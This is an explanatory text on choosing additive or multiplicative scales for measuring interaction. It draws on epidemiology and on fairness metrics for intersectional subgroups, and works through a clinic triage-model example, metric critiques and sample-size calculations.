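If a treatment multiplies risk by roughly the same factor across studies, that factor may reflect how the treatment works, so a departure from it would be more surprising than a change in the risk difference. Researchers tested this argument for the multiplicative scale by checking for heterogeneity in meta-analyses, which combine several studies of the same question. A meta-analysis is heterogeneous if effects differ between its studies by more than chance would explain.

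VanderWeele and Knol summarize three such surveys. Engels and colleagues (2000) examined 125 meta-analyses and, with a p-value threshold of 0.10, found heterogeneity in 47% of them when they measured effects as risk differences and in 35% when they used odds ratios. In 86% of the meta-analyses, the p-value was lower for risk differences. Sterne and Egger (2001) used a threshold of 0.05 on 78 meta-analyses and found heterogeneity in 35% with risk differences, 29% with odds ratios and 27% with risk ratios. Deeks and Altman (2003) examined 1,889 meta-analyses and also found more heterogeneity with risk differences.

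Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, objected that these tests may have had more power on one scale than on the other. They simulated trials in two populations, with 75 people in each treatment group. In one population, 20.6% of people had the outcome with or without treatment. In the other, treatment raised the rate from 27% to 46%. Treatment changed the rate in only one population, so its effect varied on every scale. Yet the test had a 47% chance of detecting this variation with risk differences and only a 35% chance with odds ratios, exactly the percentages that Engels and colleagues had reported. Other examples can give the test less power for risk differences. Shrier and colleagues concluded that the claim that risk differences are more heterogeneous is tentative at best.

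The simulation shows that unequal power could have produced the published pattern, but it doesn't establish that it did. Later surveys relied less on tests and more on I², which estimates the share of variation in results due to real differences between studies rather than sampling noise. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) analyzed 3,873 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes and found that average I² was highest for risk differences and similar for odds ratios and risk ratios.

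Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, repeated the comparison on 64,929 meta-analyses. In about 40% of them, I² was more than one percentage point higher for risk differences than for the ratio measures, and in 10% to 15% it was more than one point lower. About 10% of the meta-analyses had significant heterogeneity for risk differences but not for ratios, and only about 1% showed the reverse.

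Using I² doesn't fully answer the objection about power, because I² compares the variation between studies with the noise within them, and the relative amount of noise can differ between scales. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that I² also rises with sample size even if the real variation stays the same. They therefore tried a second measure, the spread between studies divided by the average effect, and again found more heterogeneity in risk differences. That measure becomes very large when the average effect is close to zero, and they present their results only as supporting evidence.

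Ratios, then, probably vary somewhat less across medical studies. But this tendency, seen over thousands of treatments, is a weak guide to any particular pair of causes. It is also hard to check in a single case, because half of the meta-analyses that Rhodes and colleagues examined contained three studies or fewer.

Some researchers also defend the odds ratio on theoretical grounds. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accepted the argument about power but were surprised that its proponents had left this theory out. One common argument is that the starting risk limits the values other measures can take. A treatment cannot add 30 percentage points to a risk of 80% or triple a risk of 40%, but it can triple the odds at any starting risk. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that such arguments concern whether a measure can take any value at a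 given starting risk. An odds ratio that could be the same in every population may still differ between populations in practice.

### Carrying an effect over to another population

Doctors often apply trial results to patients who differ from those in the trial, and recent work has asked which measure makes this easiest. In *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, Doi and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the risk ratio with the odds ratio. Their argument is circular if it starts from a model in which the odds ratio is constant.

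Odds ratios also have a peculiar drawback, which Colnet and colleagues illustrate with an invented population of 2,200 people, half of them treated.

| | Had the outcome, treated | Had the outcome, untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 6.0 |
| Men | 35 of 1,000 | 6 of 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 95 of 1,100 | 26 of 1,100 | 3.9 |

Treatment multiplies the odds by six for both women and men, but by only 3.9 for the whole population. The treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of women and men, so a difference in that mix does not explain the lower figure. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because it can behave this way. Risk differences and risk ratios are collapsible, meaning that the overall figure is always a weighted average of the subgroup figures.

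Two populations can therefore have different overall odds ratios just because they contain different proportions of high-risk people, even if the odds ratio within each subgroup is the same in both. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is about the bias this causes in meta-analyses. A risk ratio that is the same in every subgroup stays the same overall when the mix changes. The paper describes switching to risk ratios as a reasonable strategy, but repeats the objection that a single risk ratio can't hold across widely varying starting risks. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) extends the warning about population mix to hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups and are common in cancer research.

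Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, build on a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps. They use Rothman's pies to argue that the best measure depends on whether an exposure raises or lowers risk. Suppose a drug harms 5% of people because of a hidden susceptibility unrelated to their other risks. In a group where 2% would suffer the same harm without the drug, it raises the risk to 6.9%. In a group where 40% would, it raises the risk to 43%. The risk differences are 4.9 and 3 percentage points, and the risk ratios are 3.45 and 1.075. But in both groups, the drug multiplies the share of people who escape harm by 0.95.

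For treatments that lower risk, the ordinary risk ratio is the stable one. A drug that prevents 40% of the strokes that would otherwise occur gives a risk ratio of 0.6 whatever the starting risk, as in the blood-pressure data. Huitfeldt and colleagues assume that the exposure never has the opposite effect on anyone and that people's susceptibility to it is unrelated to their starting risk, and they call these assumptions strong.

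Smoking and asbestos both raise the risk of lung cancer, so on this reasoning researchers should compare the shares of people who stay free of it. Multiplying those shares predicts a risk of 0.0151 for people with both exposures. Because the disease is rare, this matches the additive prediction to four decimal places, so looking for a stable ratio leads to nearly the same result as using the additive scale in this case.

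Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is the easiest measure to carry over to a new population. Researchers have to adjust only for characteristics that change the risk difference and are more or less common in the new population. With other measures, they may have to adjust for every characteristic that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. The blood-pressure drugs, for example, prevented 6 strokes per thousand lower-risk patients and 80 per thousand higher-risk patients. If one patient in ten is at higher risk in a new population, and nothing else that changes the difference varies, the drugs should prevent 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 80 = 13.4 strokes per thousand. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles that includes the same point about risk differences.

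This doesn't contradict the surveys of meta-analyses, because a measure can be easy to carry over without being constant. In the blood-pressure data, the risk ratio is the same in both groups, while the risk difference is 13 times as large in one group as in the other. Colnet and colleagues also find that the risk difference can, in general, separate a treatment's effect from the starting risk, but for yes-or-no outcomes it does so only at some starting risks.

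### Reporting both scales

VanderWeele and Knol recommend that researchers almost always report interaction on both scales. They cite a review by Knol and colleagues (2009) of 75 studies, picked at random from five leading epidemiology journals. In 61% of the studies, researchers had checked whether an effect varied between groups or whether two exposures interacted, but only one study gave a measure of additive interaction. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, since standard software calculates the multiplicative measure automatically and the additive one takes extra work.

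Reporting a result on only one scale can change what people do. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat patients depended on the scale used to describe the benefit. Readers who see only the ratio of 0.78 for smoking and asbestos could easily conclude that smokers have less reason than others to worry about asbestos.

Drug regulators face the same choice when they ask whether a treatment works better for some patients. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) reproduces an example from the US Food and Drug Administration in which a drug has a larger effect in one subgroup by risk difference, a larger effect in the remaining patients by risk ratio, and the same effect in both by odds ratio. The European Medicines Agency suggests using the scale of the usual statistical models and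 considering the scale on which the effect is more consistent. That advice makes sense for summarizing a drug's effect in one number, but it is risky for an evaluator looking for interactions. In the clinic's table, it would favor failure ratios, the scale on which the interaction disappears.

Whitcomb and Naimi note that epidemiologists have recently tended to favor the additive scale. They consider it an open question whether additive models describe causes better, and advise researchers to calculate interaction on both scales and report any disagreement openly. They also point to an argument for using the additive scale, whatever the underlying disease process, to judge how many cases an intervention could prevent.

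## Choosing the scale for model failures

A fairness metric that compares groups either subtracts one rate from another or divides one by the other, so an evaluator who adopts a well-known metric also adopts its scale. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Base Metric* that evaluators should justify their choice of scale, how they weight the groups, and how they combine many gaps into one score. They trained seven models on census data and ranked them with a range of metrics, and each model ranked fairest on at least one. The metrics based on gaps between groups all used differences, so including ratios could make the rankings disagree even more.

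### The scales inside common measures

The four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted for hiring and promotion, compares selection rates as ratios. If an employer selects members of one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) extends the rule to combinations of traits by comparing every pair of subgroups and keeping the lowest ratio.

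In the clinic, the favorable outcome is that the model marks an urgent message as urgent. It does so for 98% of urgent messages from younger native writers and 90% of those from older non-native writers. The ratio is 0.92, so the model would pass the four-fifths test, even though it fails five times as often for the older non-native writers. Any model that is right at least 80% of the time in every subgroup will pass a four-fifths test on accuracy, however unequal its failure rates are.

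New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 also uses ratios of favorable outcomes. It requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category to get an "impact ratio", and does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50% of white men, its most selected category, and 35% of Black women, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.70. For tools that give only scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio.

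*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) turns the four-fifths rule into a sliding scale called differential fairness. For every outcome and every pair of subgroups, the ratio of the two subgroups' probabilities of receiving that outcome must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. A model's score is the smallest ε that meets this condition, or the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22, and a model that gives every subgroup the same outcome probabilities scores 0.

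Differential fairness covers every outcome, including failures. Among the clinic's urgent messages, the largest ratio is the fivefold gap in failure rates, so ε is ln 5, or 1.61. Some later versions, such as the one in *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), use only a performance measure for which higher is better. Applied to the clinic's success rates, that version gives ln(98/90), or 0.09. An evaluator who reports a differential fairness score therefore has to state which outcomes it covers.

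The clinic's score of 1.61 is the sum of ln 2 for non-native writing and ln 2.5 for older age. Because the failure rates multiply, the combination adds nothing to the two separate effects on this scale.

Differential fairness has a practical advantage when there are many traits, because an evaluator who keeps its score, ε, low for the full combinations also keeps it low for each trait alone. Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for the full combinations is never lower than ε for any broader grouping. The failure rate for all older writers, for example, is an average of the rates for older native and older non-native writers, so it lies between them. In Foulds and colleagues' invented admissions data, ε is 1.51 for gender and race combined, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

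### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues measure subgroup unfairness with a difference, multiplying the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The table shows this measure for the clinic, assuming that older non-native writers send 1% of urgent messages and younger native writers send 81%. The overall failure rate is then 2.53%.

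| | Share of urgent messages | Failure rate | Gap from overall rate | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger native | 81% | 2% | 0.53 points | 0.43 points |
| Younger non-native | 9% | 4% | 1.47 points | 0.13 points |
| Older native | 9% | 5% | 2.47 points | 0.22 points |
| Older non-native | 1% | 10% | 7.47 points | 0.07 points |

The worst-served group has the lowest score. The highest belongs to younger native writers, whom the model serves best.

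In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich and colleagues object that this weighting lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people a fairness test is meant to protect. A group one-tenth the size of another can have ten times the gap before the model fails the test. If a group's share is below the tolerance, the test hardly constrains the model. For example, if the clinic allowed a score of up to 1 point, the model could miss every urgent message from older non-native writers and still pass with a score of 0.97.

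Weighting each group's gap by the group's share of messages reduces the statistical error for small groups. In a random sample of 10,000 urgent messages, about 100 would come from older non-native writers, and the typical error in their estimated failure rate would be 3 percentage points. Multiplying by their 1% share reduces that error to 0.03 points. Smaller groups have noisier rates, but their weights shrink faster than the noise grows. Kearns and colleagues prove that an evaluator can therefore use one large sample to estimate the weighted gaps of a very large collection of groups. Without the weight, the evaluator needs enough messages from each group, and Gohar and Cheng note that evaluators using differential fairness run short of data when they combine many traits.

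Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that the weight discourages evaluators from collecting data on small groups. If a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. They tested this by training models on growing samples of small subgroups. The unfairness score rose for every subgroup in two of the four datasets they discuss and for most subgroups in the other two. It didn't rise this way when they enlarged the whole dataset proportionally.

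An evaluator could avoid this second problem by collecting extra messages from a small group while still weighting the group's gap by its share of the clinic's patients. This would also be closer to the original definition, which uses shares of the population, but it would not address the first objection.

Weighting by group size makes sense if the evaluator wants to count failures. Multiplying the score for older non-native writers by the 10,000 messages shows that they have about 7.5 more failures than they would at the overall rate. Foulds and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about the total benefit to the population could defend this weighting, but they leave it out because it gives minorities too little protection. Monnier and colleagues mention giving small groups extra weight instead, which would make the noisiest estimates count the most.

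Audit rules can also exempt small groups openly. New York City's 2023 rules for Local Law 144 let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. A reader can then calculate the missing ratio, though with so few people it may be mostly noise. Under a similar rule, the clinic's auditor could leave out older non-native writers.

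### Low rates and leveling down

A tolerance in percentage points becomes easier to meet as rates fall. *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition* (Mossé, 2023) shows how this can allow serious unfairness. Suppose two similarly qualified students apply to many universities. One has no chance at any of them, and the other has a small chance at each. The difference at each university is tiny, but with enough applications the second student is almost certain to get in somewhere. Limiting the ratio of their chances at each university prevents this, because the ratio of their chances of getting in somewhere can't exceed the largest of those ratios.

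Mossé discusses how a system treats similar individuals, but the same arithmetic applies to failure rates in different groups. If a model misses 0.1% of one group's urgent messages and 0.5% of another's, the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. For patients who each send 100 urgent messages, the chance of at least one miss is 9.5% in the first group and 39.4% in the second, assuming that misses are independent. An evaluator can still use differences without understating this harm by comparing the share of patients with at least one miss instead of the share of messages missed.

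Measures based on ratios can favor a model that is worse for every group. Maheshwari and colleagues compare a model whose success rates are 50% for the worst-served group and 60% for the best-served with one whose rates are 65% and 95%. Differential fairness favors the first model because the ratio between its rates is closer to 1, even though the second is better for both groups. A developer can therefore improve the score by making the model worse for the best-served group, which philosophers call leveling down. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that also accounts for how badly the model serves the worst-served group. When they tested existing methods for making models fairer, they found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

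Differences have the same weakness, since the gap is 10 points in the first model and 30 in the second. If the clinic's failure rate for younger native writers rose from 2% to 5%, no group would be better served, yet the largest ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the largest difference from 8 points to 6. The additive interaction would move the other way, growing from 3 points to 6. An evaluator should therefore publish each group's failure rate alongside any score.

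### An experiment with added and interacting bias

None of these metrics subtracts the separate effects of the traits, so none measures interaction. Kanubala and Valera tested the consequences with five synthetic datasets of 10,000 loan decisions each. In each dataset, separate coin flips set the applicant's gender and race. A score based on income, savings and the requested loan determined approval, and three coefficients shifted the approval threshold.

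| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One trait | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Added bias | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Interacting bias | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both kinds | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the decisions. One was based on the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest, two were forms of differential fairness, and the fourth was the size-weighted difference of Kearns and colleagues. The scores were higher for added bias than for interacting bias, and highest for both kinds together. They concluded that the metrics are more sensitive to added bias and could underestimate discrimination that occurs only in a combination of traits. They also trained a classifier on each dataset and reached a similar conclusion from eight metrics of its predictions.

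The datasets don't fit the paper's definitions very well. Kanubala and Valera define intersectional discrimination as an additive interaction in approval rates with no overall gap between genders or between races. But their coefficient for interacting bias shifts the threshold for only one of the four groups. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants in three groups and 30% of Black women. The interaction is −20 points, but the approval rate is also 10 points lower for women than for men, and for Black applicants than for white ones. By the paper's definitions, this is a mixture of added and interacting bias. The dataset could meet the definition of intersectional discrimination only if the traits' effects on education and income happened to cancel the overall gaps.

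When the four groups are of equal size, that definition is very narrow, because both overall gaps can be zero only if the group with both traits has the same approval rate as the group with neither. The hypothetical classifier of Kearns and colleagues, which favors Black men and white women, meets this condition. A lender that discriminates only against Black women doesn't meet it, because their lower approval rate creates overall gaps by both race and sex.

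The dataset for added bias has a different problem. Its coefficients add in the threshold, but the definition requires effects to add in approval rates. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, the lender approves half of the reference group, and a coefficient of 1 shifts the threshold by one standard deviation. The four approval rates are then 50%, 80%, 82% and 96%, which gives an additive interaction of about −16 percentage points. If a coefficient of 1 shifts the threshold by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the interaction almost disappears. The paper doesn't give the four approval rates, so the size of the interaction in its dataset is unclear.

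The coefficients don't explain the ranking of the datasets either. The threshold for the group with both traits shifts by 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75 in the dataset with added bias and by 2.00 in the one with interacting bias. If nothing else differed, a metric comparing the best- and worst-treated groups would score the second dataset higher, but Kanubala and Valera found the opposite. Something else must have affected the order, perhaps the traits' effects on income and savings, or chance, since they generated each dataset only once.

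So the experiment doesn't show that the metrics are more sensitive to added bias. It also concludes that the metrics can't distinguish the two kinds, which follows from arithmetic. Suppose one model has failure rates of 2%, 4%, 5% and 7%, where the effects of the traits add exactly, and another has rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 7%, where neither trait has any effect without the other. The largest difference is 5 points and the largest ratio is 3.5 in both models, so any metric based on the worst pair of groups gives them the same score.

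### Harm without interaction

Kanubala and Valera want intersectional metrics to isolate interaction because they see it as central to the legal and social idea of intersectionality. But a patient whose urgent message goes unread is no better off if the failure came from the separate effects of two traits adding up. Foulds and colleagues drew on the same body of theory, but their requirements don't mention interaction. They require that a fairness measure protect every combination of traits as well as each trait alone, protect minorities, and correct systematic differences between groups.

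Finding no interaction in a table of rates also doesn't refute the theory of intersectionality. The finding may depend on the scale, as it does in the clinic. If the sample is small, the evaluator may have missed the interaction. And the effects of two traits can add exactly even when many failures require both, as with the two towns in the section on epidemiology.

Interaction matters more for choosing a remedy. Suppose the clinic found fixes that cut the failure rate by 2 points for all non-native writers and by 3 points for all older writers. If the effects of age and non-native status simply added, the two fixes would bring every group to 2%. With the clinic's actual rates, the fixes would leave older non-native writers at 5%, and the clinic would need another fix to remove the 3-point gap.

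### A scale for each purpose

| Purpose or type of data | What to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting people harmed or ranking fixes | Differences in failure rates, multiplied by the number of cases | The result is a number of failures |
| Comparing settings with different base rates | Failure ratios if failures are rare, odds ratios if they are common | The same gap in points can be large in one setting and small in another |
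| Meeting a legal ratio test | The ratio in the legal rule | The rule determines the outcome and the comparison group |
| Accuracy near 100% | Failures per 1,000 or 10,000 cases, with failure ratios alongside | Ratios of success rates are all close to 1 |
| Ordinal ratings, such as 1 to 5 for harm | Differences in the share of ratings at or above each level | The steps between ratings may not be equal |

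**Ranking fixes.** Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 urgent messages, with the group shares given earlier. Removing the effect of non-native writing would prevent 18 failures among younger writers and 5 among older ones, or 23 in all. Removing the effect of age would prevent 27 among native writers and 6 among non-native writers, or 33 in all. Removing only the additive interaction would prevent 3. If the three fixes cost the same and the clinic wants to prevent as many failures as possible, it should start with age. It might still choose, for reasons of fairness, to help older non-native writers first because their failure rate is the highest.

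**Different base rates.** Suppose a second clinic receives harder messages, and the model's failure rates there are 12%, 20%, 25% and 38%. The interaction in the second clinic is larger than in the first on the additive scale (5 points versus 3), smaller by the ratio of failure ratios (0.91 versus 1) and about the same by the ratio of odds ratios (1.00 versus 1.03).

The combination causes more extra failures per message at the second clinic. Ratios are more useful for checking whether the model shows a similar pattern on easy and hard messages, but failure ratios have a ceiling. If the reference group fails 60% of the time, no other group can have a failure ratio above 1.67. Odds ratios have no such limit, so they are better when failures are common. However, they are harder to interpret, and pooling groups can change them even when nothing else has changed, so the evaluator should also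 report the failure rates.

**Legal tests.** An evaluator can't replace a legally required ratio with a difference just because the difference seems more informative. But passing the test doesn't show that the model serves every group well, as the clinic's ratio of 0.92 illustrates. The legal force of such tests can also change. In April 2025, a presidential order directed US federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, which the four-fifths rule helps detect.

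**Accuracy near 100%.** Suppose accuracy is 99.9% with neither trait, 99.8% with either one alone and 99.5% with both. The failure rates are then 1, 2, 2 and 5 per thousand. The combination fails at five times the reference rate, and additive interaction accounts for 2 of its 5 failures per thousand. The success rates look almost equal, since the lowest is 0.996 times the highest. With 1,000 cases in each cell, though, one more failure in the reference group would halve the fivefold ratio, so the evaluator should also report the counts.

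**Ordinal ratings.** An average rating treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend. Averages can also hide interactions that cancel each other out. Suppose raters score the harmfulness of a model's answers from 1 to 5, with the following results.

| | Ratings | Average | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | All 2 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
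| First only | Half 2, half 3 | 2.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Second only | Half 2, half 3 | 2.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Both | Half 2, half 4 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |

The averages show no interaction, since 3.0 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 2.0 = 0. The share of answers rated 3 or more has an interaction of −50 points, and the share rated 4 or more has one of +50 points. If a rating of 4 means that an answer could injure someone, the second interaction is the important one, and it is not visible in the averages. The evaluator should decide beforehand which rating counts as a failure and also report the shares at the other levels, because a single cut-off can create an interaction by itself.

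The additive scale is the best choice for the clinic's main analysis because the clinic has to decide where to spend money, and missed urgent messages are harms it can count. The main result is then the 3-point interaction. The evaluator should also report that the ratio of failure ratios is 1, so that readers can see that the result depends on the scale.

### When to choose the scale in advance

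An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results whenever a decision depends on the scale, as in a test for interaction or a rule for whether to release a model. If both traits affect the failure rate, an evaluator with enough data can always find an interaction by trying both differences and failure ratios and reporting whichever shows one. Someone who wants to report no interaction can often pick the scale that shows none, as in the clinic.

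An evaluation plan should specify more than the scale, because other choices can change the result just as much. A plan for the clinic might state that a failure is an urgent message marked as routine, that the comparison group is younger native writers, that the evaluator will measure interaction as a difference in failure rates, and that the clinic will act on an interaction of 2 percentage points or more. It should also state how the evaluator will handle very small groups. Otherwise, the evaluator could drop an awkward result by calling the group too small to analyze.

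An evaluator who only describes the results doesn't need to choose a scale in advance. If the evaluator publishes the number of messages and failures in each group, readers can calculate the other measures themselves. A crossover doesn't require a choice of scale either, since it is an interaction on every scale.

Sometimes the data show that the planned scale was a poor choice, for example because three of the four groups had no failures. The evaluator should still report the planned result, explain the problem, and use new messages to test any conclusion drawn from a different scale.

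## Deciding which subgroups to test and how much data to collect

An evaluation plan also has to list the subgroups to test, and the list grows quickly with the number of traits. Six traits form 15 pairs. If each trait has three values, each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 135 subgroups. The 20 triples have 27 combinations each, which makes 540 subgroups, and all six traits together form 729. The table shows how many of 10,000 cases would fall in each subgroup if every value were equally common.

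| Traits combined | Subgroups | Cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 3,333 |
| Two | 135 | 1,111 |
| Three | 540 | 370 |
| All six | 729 | 14 |

With only 14 cases, a subgroup with a true failure rate of 10% would show no failures at all 23% of the time.

Realistic categories produce even more subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* counts 2,592 for a European audit with three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Adding three age bands would raise the total to 7,776.

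### Pairs or deeper combinations

Testing pairs of traits can miss failures that depend on three traits, just as testing single traits can miss failures that depend on pairs. Suppose each case has three yes-or-no traits, all eight combinations are equally common, and the model fails whenever an odd number of the traits are present. The failure rate is then 50% for each single trait and each pair, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of all three.

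Testing every combination of traits produces more false discoveries than testing a few. VanderWeele and Knol describe a common alternative, which is to use knowledge of the subject to decide in advance which traits are most likely to matter, and to test only those. For a trait such as age, the evaluator also has to choose the cut-off. Trying 60, 65 and 70 and keeping the most striking result amounts to running three tests.

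To check whether a model serves a subgroup badly, an evaluator needs the same number of cases from that subgroup however many traits define it, though more traits make those cases harder to find. Detecting an interaction does take more cases as traits are added. A three-way interaction compares eight cells instead of the four in a two-way interaction, so its estimate is noisier, and detecting one of the same size takes about four times as many cases in total. A reasonable plan for most audits is to test all pairs of the chosen traits and add a deeper combination only if there is a specific reason to suspect it, such as user complaints.

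### What merging categories hides

Merging categories gives the evaluator larger subgroups, but only an average failure rate across the merged categories. Suppose the clinic has 100 urgent messages from older non-native writers, 80 by Spanish speakers and 20 by Vietnamese speakers. If the model misses 4 of the Spanish speakers' messages and 6 of the Vietnamese speakers' messages, the merged failure rate is 10%, but the separate rates are 5% and 30%.

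Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examined the label "Asian Pacific Islander", which covers groups as different as Hmong, Japanese and Asian Indian people. They trained models on US census data with this group whole, split in two or split into more than ten, and in each case measured fairness between the finest groups. Training on the finest labels didn't always give the fairest model, so they advise developers to choose training labels partly by experiment. For evaluation, they recommend using the finest categories available, adding error bars, and reporting results for the larger group as well. Their own comparison included only groups with at least 300 people and at least 30 with each outcome.

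A leftover category can also consist mostly of one identifiable group. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic. An evaluator who dropped "Other" as miscellaneous would have excluded mostly Hispanic people.

Merging categories makes most sense when the evaluator expects the model to fail for the same reason in each one, for instance because speakers of two languages make similar mistakes when writing in English. The evaluator should decide whether to merge before seeing the failure counts, and should keep the original labels in the data. Partial pooling can make merging unnecessary, because it uses data from the other subgroups to make the estimate for a small subgroup more stable.

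### How many cases a test needs

The required number of cases depends on the size of the effect, the noise in its estimate, and how often the evaluator is willing to miss it. Evaluators often choose a power of 80%, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

A failure rate p estimated from n cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of a difference between two separate groups is the sum of their variances, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the estimated difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. With n cases in each group, this gives:

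n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For the 8-point gap between older non-native writers and younger native writers, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.08² ≈ 135

The evaluator therefore needs about 135 urgent messages from each group.

The additive interaction involves all four cells, so the variances of all four add up:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384 + 0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.03² ≈ 1,700

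That is 1,700 messages in each cell, or 6,800 in total. Most of the increase comes from the smaller effect. A gap of 8 points is 2.7 times as large as an interaction of 3 points, and the required number of cases grows with the square of that ratio, which is about 7. The two extra cells account for the rest.

VanderWeele and Knol note that detecting an interaction generally requires a larger sample than detecting an overall effect. They add that when both traits raise the risk and the interaction is positive, a test on the additive scale usually has more power than one on the multiplicative scale.

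Testing many subgroups increases the required sample size further. With 100 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 100, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.48. Detecting the interaction then takes about 4,050 messages per cell, and detecting the 8-point gap takes about 320 per group.

These figures assume that each message is independent evidence. If patients send several messages each and failures cluster by patient, the evaluator needs more data. With m messages per patient and a correlation r between failures on the same patient's messages, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five messages per patient and a correlation of 0.2, a requirement of 1,700 would rise to about 3,060.

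### What a fixed dataset can detect

Often the data already exist, and the evaluator can only calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a test would detect with the chosen power. At 80% power and the 5% significance level, it is 2.80 times the standard error.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 urgent messages in the proportions given earlier: 8,100 from younger native writers, 900 from each middle group and 100 from older non-native writers. With the failure rates in the clinic's table, the standard error of the additive interaction is:

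√(0.0196/8,100 + 0.0384/900 + 0.0475/900 + 0.0900/100) ≈ 0.032

This calculation therefore gives a minimum detectable interaction of about 9 points. The actual minimum is closer to 11, because such a large interaction would raise the failure rate among older non-native writers and make the estimate of that rate noisier. The 100 messages from that group contribute 90% of the variance, so collecting more messages from the other groups would hardly help.

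The clinic's actual interaction is 3 points, and a test on this dataset would detect it only about 16% of the time. An estimate has to reach about 6 points to be significant, so an evaluator who detected this interaction would report it as at least twice its true size.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure tested on simulated patients, reports the minimum detectable effect next to each gap. It calculates this effect from the number of people with the disease in the smallest group, since a model can miss a disease only in people who have it. In the simulation, the gap between age groups was 11 points and wasn't significant for any of 16 diseases. But the minimum detectable effect was 33 points, so the result did not show that the model treated age groups equally. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three people with the disease, which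 gave a minimum detectable effect of 102 points, larger than any possible gap.

An estimated gap can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be significant, because significance requires only 1.96 standard errors, which is 70% of that effect. Calculating the minimum detectable effect from the smallest group also makes it conservative, because the widest gap may be between larger groups. In the simulation by Roy and colleagues, seven traits had an average gap below their minimum detectable effect but were still significant for all 16 diseases.

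### A test that adapts to the size of the subgroup

These formulas assume that estimates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are few. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes a test that switches methods when data are scarce. The test, called Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, compares the rate of favorable decisions in a subgroup with the rate among everyone else. It uses four counts, the favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the subgroup.

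If every count is at least 30, the test uses the standard error, as above. The threshold applies to each count, not to the subgroup's size. In the clinic, where failures replace unfavorable decisions, a group with a 10% failure rate needs about 300 messages to reach 30 failures.

If any of the four counts is below 30, the test uses Bayesian statistics. It starts with a flat prior, which treats all possible values of the underlying rates as equally likely, and updates it with the counts. It then draws many sets of rates from the updated distribution and calculates the subgroup's disparity in each. The test flags the subgroup if the middle 95% of these disparities doesn't include zero.

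A subgroup of two people in US census data shows why the second method is necessary. A classifier predicted a low income for both, so the observed rate of high-income predictions was 0%. The standard formula estimates zero variance for a rate of 0%, so it put the disparity between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too narrow an interval for two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

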